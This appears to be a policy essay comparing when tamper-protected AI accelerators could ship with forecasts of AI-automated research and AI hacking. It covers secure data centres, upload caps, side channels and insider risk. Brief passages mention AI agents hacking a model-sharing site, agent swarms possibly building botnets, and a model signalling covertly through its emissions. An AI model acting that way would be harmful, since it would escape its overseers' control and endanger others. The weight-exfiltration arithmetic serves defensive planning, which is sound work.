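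A rival would gain more from stealing a model that can do much of a developer's research than one that only answers customers' questions, because it could use the stolen model to build better ones. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the speed of the increase is better evidence than the exact percentage.

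Doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup of researchers' work. Capabilities grow through both larger training runs and better methods. Cotra estimates that if training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labor when computing power is fixed. A twofold to threefold increase in output then takes four to nine times the labor. Because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the speedup needed today at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

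Those staff reports support her figure only weakly, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. The result also depends on the square-root assumption. If experiments matter less than labor, a smaller speedup would be enough.

The METR report also changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. On November 10, all of them predicted that it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. By their estimate, AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which is five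 months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
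| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree partly because they share data, most of it from Anthropic and METR. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. The February date also relies on model runs that match METR's estimate, and these may be a poor guide to how progress normally continues because they are unusual. Before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

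The group's forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Forecasts that change this quickly could also move later again.

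Other people's forecasts give little reason to expect a long delay before dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. He found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had mostly expected slower progress. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

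That record helps in judging the predictions of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues quote him as writing that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor. Even if it took three times as long, AI would reach that point within about six years of his statement, possibly well before the central estimate of when the chip will be available.

### AI that gives attackers major cyber capability

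As AI gets better at hacking, models become both more attractive and easier to steal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports the British government's assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. At that rate they grow at least eightfold in a year, rather than less than threefold. The time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to about ten hours.

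The same essay puts the leading developers' security at roughly SL3 and says the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. By that standard, this trigger arrived in the spring of 2026. Amodei's threshold for alarm is higher. In September 2026 he discussed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes him as worrying that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That would be between March and September 2027. Tripling the 12 months, as Todd's findings would allow, gives September 2029.

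This trigger creates less need for tamper protection than the other two, because AI that can hack mostly attacks software and networks. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview. The group could use the model without taking its weights, so a better chip would not have stopped it. Memory isolation and code verification on the accelerator would help a great deal, though, against an intruder who controls the host.

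A chip with those features but no tamper protection could skip the research stage. On the assumptions above, it would ship in February 2029 in the early case and November 2031 in the central one. It would not qualify as able to resist state attackers, but it would defend against much of what an AI capable of hacking can do remotely.

### The size of the gap

The table gives the years between each trigger and the first qualifying shipment.

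| Trigger | Assumed date | Early (August 2030) | Central (May 2033) | Late (October 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold, if already crossed | November 2026 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, earliest method | February 2027 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, latest method | June 2028 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Amodei's botnet warning, later end | September 2027 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
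| The same warning, taking three times as long | September 2029 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The chip arrives after the dangerous capabilities in every pairing. A developer that waits for the chip to pass a test waits another year in the early case, two in the central case and almost three in the late case. Developers may also need the chip somewhat before the dates in the table, because a model's weights exist during training, before anyone has measured the finished model's capabilities.

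On the central schedule, the chip would arrive in time only if the superhuman AI researcher came about five years later than the slowest of the AI Futures Project's methods predicts. Forecasts have been wrong by that much before, but in recent cases AI capabilities have mostly arrived earlier than forecast, not later.

The SL5 Task Force reached a similar conclusion before METR published its findings. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* judges it likely that, on the default path, SL5 "will not be realized before automated AI R&D thresholds are reached". The judgment covers the whole security program, and the Task Force gives no calculation for it. The Task Force also has a reason to stress the danger, since it exists to speed up the work. A site with ordinary accelerators could still reach SL5 sooner for inference, but a developer that wants SL5 for training and research, with accelerators that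 meet the Task Force's standard, has to wait for those accelerators.

Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

### Whether the gap matters less than it seems

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer one reason for doubt in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will limit how fast its effects spread. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where they would expect fast progress. AI could therefore double the pace of benchmark gains and still be far from replacing researchers who decide what is worth studying.

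If they are right, the second trigger may come years later than the AI Futures Project expects, and a stolen model would give a rival less of an immediate advantage. A late chip would then do less harm, but a secure chip would still be needed, because a state can steal a model as soon as it exists and use it later. A rival AI company would also be among the quickest to adopt a stolen model, since it already has the engineers and the accelerators to run it.

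AI could also speed up the defensive work, which could bring the date forward considerably. Suppose superhuman AI researchers arrive in December 2027 and make the remaining research, design and software work four times as fast. By then, the vendor in the central case would have finished 6 of its 18 months of research. The remaining 12 months would shrink to 3, the 33 months of design before tape-out to about 8, and the 8-month software delay to 2. The 12 months between tape-out and first shipment depend mainly on the factory, so they would stay the same. The chip would ship in January 2030, about 25 months after the AI researchers arrive and more than three years earlier than in the central case.

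| Speedup from December 2027 | First shipment | Gap after December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the central case | May 2033 | 5.4 years |
| Twice as fast | February 2031 | 3.2 years |
| Four times as fast | January 2030 | 2.1 years |
| Instant, except for the factory | December 2028 | 1 year |

Faster AI progress could bring the chip earlier, but the models that need protection would still come first. A fourfold speedup may be too optimistic for tamper protection, because engineers have to heat, cool and break real packages to find out whether the sensors work. A developer would also have to use some of its best AI's time on chip security while its competitors used theirs to build better models.

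### What a slowdown buys

Anthropic has already delayed some of its work for the sake of security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.

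Taken at face value, six weeks cover about 2% of the central gap for a superhuman AI researcher, but the real effect is probably smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues and the next training run can start with better methods. He thinks his model slightly understates the postponement.

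A waiting period, in which a developer has to wait a set time before using a new model to improve later ones, would slow progress more. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length, applied throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. If that requirement started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

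Two months would cover about 3% of the central gap and 8% of the smallest gap in the table for a superhuman AI researcher. Waiting for the chip would require a slowdown lasting years. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so waiting without China's agreement would use up that lead long before the central date. Lifland concludes that a slowdown of many years probably needs international coordination. Amodei disagrees about the aim, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he supports a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

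A short delay is more useful for improving the security of accelerators a developer already owns than for developing new ones. In six weeks, engineers could restrict access to the weights, reduce how much data can leave a cluster, or turn on confidential computing where the chips support it. Six weeks is too short even to take a new chip from tape-out to the end of its first factory run.

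## Choosing what to do if the chips come late

A developer that expects to wait years for a qualifying accelerator has to run its models on existing chips in the meantime. It can build a site that makes up for much of what those chips lack, or accept that a determined state may steal the weights. Governments and large chip buyers can also spend money to make the accelerator available sooner. These measures are hard to time because several take years and have to start before anyone knows how long the wait will be.

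### A data center built for one job

In August 2026, RAND proposed "secure inference data centers", purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models. The design divides each site into partitions, so an intruder who takes over one does not control the rest. For example, one partition could receive users' questions while another holds the weights and computes the answers.

Data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, connect the partitions. In the usual optical version, one end has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so changing the software can't reverse the flow. An attacker who smuggles a malicious program in with a question can't extract the weights through the same link.

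The model's answers still have to leave, and an outgoing diode would carry stolen weights just as well. Outbound protection therefore depends on rules about what may cross, which RAND wants engineers to verify formally. A rule might allow only text and limit the length of each message. Engineers can prove that a small circuit always enforces such a rule, but they can't realistically do this for a whole accelerator, which has billions of transistors and a design the vendor keeps secret. So RAND favors minimal, purpose-built features and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance.

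A site built today has to use accelerators that a state may know how to compromise. A compromised accelerator could read every weight it holds, but the attacker would still have to get the weights out through a link that passes only short answers. The weights' safety then depends mostly on parts much simpler than the accelerator. The link helps less if an attacker has altered the accelerator to produce wrong answers, because a wrong answer can still have the permitted form.

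RAND says these centers "can be implemented today using proven technologies", but it also recommends that organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so a center would still take time to build. If a new site takes two years, as other large data centers do, one started now would open around December 2028. That is later than any of the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher. A small site in a converted building could open sooner.

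The design also makes the centers much less flexible for users. With limited connectivity, a model could not freely browse the web or work inside a customer's systems. With fixed software, engineers could not patch the serving code every week or swap in a new model as soon as it is ready. Restricted physical access would slow repairs. RAND therefore recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the constraints limit their wider use.

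*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes similar choices for an AI data center facing a state attacker. Its proposed site tolerates delays and interruptions, has no networking, restricts what people can bring in, and keeps on-site staff to a minimum. The paper also concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose design "has limited upside". If this is right, developers would find it harder to protect training and research, where the software changes every day.

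### Protection around the chip

The SL5 Standard is for those developers. Thiergart and colleagues describe an isolated network that can span several sites and support nearly all of a developer's work. Each weight enclave inside it must fit in one facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Traffic between buildings on the wider network passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

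The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material. The shielded racks also guard against an advanced model sending messages by modulating its own emissions, a possibility that Thiergart and colleagues mention.

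A developer can buy or build all of these measures without waiting for a chip vendor, but they only partly replace the five hardware requirements.

| Measure | Requirement it can largely replace | Requirements whose absence it makes less harmful | Who or what still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Root of trust, against impostors outside the site | Memory isolation; code verification | Anyone already inside the network |
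| Cap on outgoing data | None | Memory isolation; code verification | Encryption keys, short secrets, and anything a person carries out |
| Shielded racks | None | None; they block emissions, which the five features do not cover | Someone who opens the rack |
| Controlled rooms with a two-person rule | Link encryption, against a lone intruder | Tamper protection | Two staff working together; tampering before delivery |

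The isolated network helps most with the root of trust, because machines outside it cannot reach the key service. An intruder who controls a host inside the network could still try to pose as an accelerator.

If the site admits only reviewed and signed software, an attacker will find it harder to take over a host. An attacker who succeeds can still read the weights from the accelerator's memory, but then has to get them out of the building.

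### How long a model takes to leave

Model weights are unusually large for secrets. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that a limit on total uploads could therefore protect them even from an attacker who fully controls the inference servers. Thiergart and colleagues require such a limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They don't specify the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the attacker is willing to wait.

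RAND's 2024 limit for an isolated SL5 network, 50 gigabytes a month, makes a useful example. It works out to about 19 kilobytes a second. For the 5-terabyte model in Dean's forecast:

5,000 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes a month = 100 months, or 8.3 years

A thief can shrink the file, perhaps to a quarter of its size, by rounding each weight to fewer bits, though this makes the model somewhat worse. If the developer runs five enclaves, each with its own cap, the thief can also take a different fifth of the model from each.

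| Limit on outgoing data | Full model (5 TB) | Rounded model (1.25 TB) | Rounded model, taken from five enclaves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the weights' size a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 8.3 years | 2.1 years | 5 months |
| 4 terabytes a month | 5 weeks | 10 days | 2 days |
| No cap, on a 1-gigabit-per-second line | 11 hours | 3 hours | 33 minutes |

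An OC5 operation can last for years, so it could continue for the 2.1 years in the second row, and certainly for five months. A developer should therefore set one cap for all its enclaves together, based on the smallest version of the model worth stealing. For a model this large, RAND's SL4 example is also stricter than its SL5 limit, because the SL4 example scales with the size of the weights and the SL5 limit is a fixed number.

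The cap of 50 gigabytes a month is enough when few people use the model. At roughly four bytes of text per token, it allows 12.5 billion tokens a month, or 12.5 million for each of 1,000 employees. It is too low for a mass product. If 100 million customers each received 10,000 tokens a month, the answers would total 4 terabytes, almost as much as the model itself. At that rate, a thief who took over the entire connection would need five weeks to copy the model, though customers would notice the outage. A thief who hid the copying in 5% of the traffic would need about two years.

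Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to stay under the cap, such as sending out only the final answer and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave. Any system that monitors that reasoning for misbehavior would then have to run inside the enclave too.

Training across several sites is much harder to fit under a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a method called DiLoCo in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Each group of chips trains on its own and exchanges results only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. If each exchange is about as large as a 5-terabyte model, the 50-gigabyte cap would allow one every eight years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day, but call the idea speculative. Without such a workaround,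 the whole training run has to fit in one facility.

Even when the cap works as intended, it doesn't protect small secrets. An attacker could extract a 256-bit encryption key in under two milliseconds at 19 kilobytes a second, so the encrypted copies of the weights need the same isolation as the running model.

The other is data sent through hidden signals. A compromised accelerator could signal by varying the timing of its answers, and a device that only counts bytes would miss it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway, placed at the edge of a cluster, that erases timing signals, analog signals and messages hidden in network headers. It is designed to let countries check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, so it does not rely on a processor that both sides would have to trust. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team. The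 gateway would be a cheap addition to a secured site, but it has to cover every route out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes the same point about network taps, which must intercept nearly all communication to be effective.

### The insider with a screwdriver

None of these limits applies to someone who physically carries the weights out. A 5-terabyte file fits on one solid-state drive, and an SL5 developer would routinely move encrypted drives between sites because the cap rules out large network transfers.

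Current chips offer little resistance to such a person. Jain and colleagues point out that someone with physical access can recover readable weights from an accelerator's memory by probing the hardware or bypassing the firmware, even with confidential computing turned on. Their proposal, CloakLM, breaks the weights into fragments and scrambles their positions in memory, so a raw copy is harder to reassemble. It needs no new chip, so a developer could use it as an extra obstacle, but it can't replace tamper protection because the chip still has to find and read the fragments to compute.

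Security therefore depends mostly on the two-person rule, which protects the site only if the two people don't collude. Suppose 30 technicians work at a site, with two chosen at random for each of 250 shifts a year. If a state recruits two of them, they have a 44% chance of sharing at least one shift within the year. If it recruits three, the chance that at least two of them will share a shift rises to 82%.

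Cutting visits to one a month would reduce the chance of the same two recruits working together in a year to less than 3%. This is a good reason for the minimal staffing that Comer and Young recommend. The site would need spare accelerators to cover the ones that fail between visits, and it should destroy failed chips there, since their fuses still contain the identity key. A developer doing research will find it hard to limit visits this much because it changes its equipment far more often.

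Attackers can also tamper with hardware before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-ray, material and electrical tests on critical components. IAPS recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and use trade rules to discourage buying sensitive components from China. Both measures would make a planted device less likely, but inspectors would find very little if a state had altered the chip's own circuits.

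A developer without tamper-protected accelerators is relying on a state being unable to recruit insiders or reach the supply chain. A secured site is more likely to withstand a state attack than an ordinary company, which RAND's experts gave poor odds, but physical security and staff vetting alone are unlikely to give as much confidence as chips that erase their data when tampered with.

### Getting the features into a vendor's plans

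The only lasting remedy is a better chip, and buyers lose their influence over it early. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to write the security features into the purchase contract as functional requirements, with the same status as speed or memory. A useful contract would also set a threshold for tamper protection and require that an independent laboratory receive the design files and early samples.

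Buyers and vendors already meet at events such as a July 2026 workshop on AI data center security at NIST, whose program listed speakers from Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon's cloud business, RAND and the SL5 Task Force (NIST, 2026). But a vendor needs to know that someone will pay before it changes a chip's architecture, and a conference talk isn't enough to establish that.

By a rough estimate, a single developer's purchase commitment could pay for research on a tamper-protected prototype and perhaps for a special version of a chip, but probably couldn't persuade a vendor to delay its main product. Limited use of one protected model might take 34,000 chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, they would cost about $1.4 billion, and a 25% premium for security would add $340 million. That premium is more than ten times the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple budgeted for the prototype research,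 but far less than the billions a vendor could lose by delaying its main product for three months.

A general product would need about 230,000 chips, which would bring the premium to $2.3 billion, closer to the cost of a short delay. Several developers together, or a government, could reach that volume. The commitment should be conditional on the chip passing its tests and should let the buyer withdraw after a set date. Otherwise the buyer could pay extra for a chip that is already outdated.

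### What a government could pay for

Competition is one reason companies won't do enough by themselves. Another, according to Nevo, is that they bear only part of the harm if a state steals or sabotages their models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the leading developers' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

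Nevo's proposed sprint would have the US National Science Foundation and the defense agency DARPA fund research on secure hardware, covering whole clusters as well as individual components. The cluster research matters if secure chips come late, because a protected enclosure around a rack of existing chips might be ready years before a protected accelerator.

For buildings, he proposes three steps. Government agencies would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and which existing sites they could convert. They would then build small pilot sites for inference but not for the main stage of training. These would host government work and, in an emergency, house any model that turned out to be dangerous after training. A full-scale site would follow, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as the Department of Energy runs its national laboratories.

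Nevo argues that creating the option of SL5 does not by itself slow AI development, and he considers each part worth doing even if the rest never happens. Research results and trained staff keep most of their value until they are needed, but at the present pace of improvement, a stockpile of accelerators would lose a third of its value every year compared with new chips. Reserving a place in the vendor's production queue would be better than stockpiling.

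### Present chips or new ones

Developers who build with present chips can start protecting their models sooner than those who wait. A state could steal a model in 2028 even if a better accelerator is due in 2033. RAND's design works with existing chips, and a developer can install an upload limit within weeks. The buildings, guards and isolated networks will also remain useful when qualifying chips arrive.

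But an inference site protects a model only after someone has moved it there. Before that, the weights sit at the training site for months, along with backups and earlier versions that may be nearly as good. A thief can copy them there instead of attacking the more heavily defended inference site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in only a few places, such as the data center that trained the model and perhaps a few others. That reduces the number of targets, but the training site is still one of them. It is also where it is least practical to keep software unchanged and admit few visitors, so a chip that protects itself would help most there.

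Experts seem to want the hardware but to doubt that it is the best use of additional money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on rankings of possible security projects by more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth. Neither is among the top six for cost-effectiveness, which are cheaper projects such as better attack testing and plans for responding to incidents. Nevo is one of the paper's senior authors, so its support for the module is not fully independent of his proposal, although the experts' scores determined the ranking.

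The strongest objection to securing training with present chips is that it slows research. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Every program must first pass testing and be signed, so a quick check that now takes minutes could take a day. Safety research may suffer more than most, because much of it consists of running many small experiments on the strongest model available. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by letting most experiments run outside the enclaves, but work that needs direct access to the weights has to stay inside.

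Nobody has measured the slowdown, but its effect on a developer's lead is easy to estimate. A developer that is 6 to 12 months ahead and works 20% more slowly than its rival loses its lead in 30 to 60 months. At half the rival's speed, it loses the lead in 12 to 24 months. The theft of a finished model could erase most of the lead at once. A 20% slowdown therefore looks worth accepting if theft is likely, as most of the security professionals polled in 2024 thought it was. Working at half speed for the five years or so until the chip arrives in the central case is much harder to justify, unless competitors accept the same restrictions.

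The two approaches compete for money less than the argument suggests, because a $30 million research program costs almost nothing next to a site worth tens of billions. A sensible plan is to move the most dangerous finished models into secured inference sites that use current chips, apply the upload cap and tighter access to training clusters immediately, and fund tamper-protection research at the same time. The full restrictions on research can wait until a model is valuable enough to justify slowing the work, provided the rooms and procedures are ready by then.

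### When each action has to start

Each date below is the latest a measure can start without delaying the first qualifying shipment or the site that receives it. That shipment comes in August 2030, May 2033 or October 2036, depending on the case. Measures that use present chips have the same date in every column because the need for them depends on AI's capabilities, which could become dangerous by 2028 whether or not the new chip is ready.

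Two rows rest on the assumptions that a testing laboratory needs two years to hire staff and buy equipment before the chips go on sale, and that vendors want firm orders a year ahead. The early case also assumes that the research starts this month, and each month of delay moves its August 2030 shipment back by a month.

| Action | Who would do it | Early case | Central case | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
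| Cap outgoing data and restrict access on clusters that hold the best models | Developer | Now | Now | Now |
| Choose an existing site to convert and begin a pilot for secure inference | Government and developer | Now | Now | Now |
| Fund tamper-protection research | Government or large chip buyer | December 2026 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Offer a vendor a conditional purchase commitment | Chip buyer | December 2026 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
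| Join the vendor's architecture work with a tamper threshold already agreed | Chip buyer | June 2028 | December 2028 | December 2030 |
| Set up a laboratory for attack testing | Government | August 2028 | September 2030 | June 2033 |
| Start building a large site for qualifying chips | Developer or cloud company | August 2028 | May 2031 | October 2034 |
| Place a firm order for the first production chips | Chip buyer | August 2029 | September 2031 | June 2034 |
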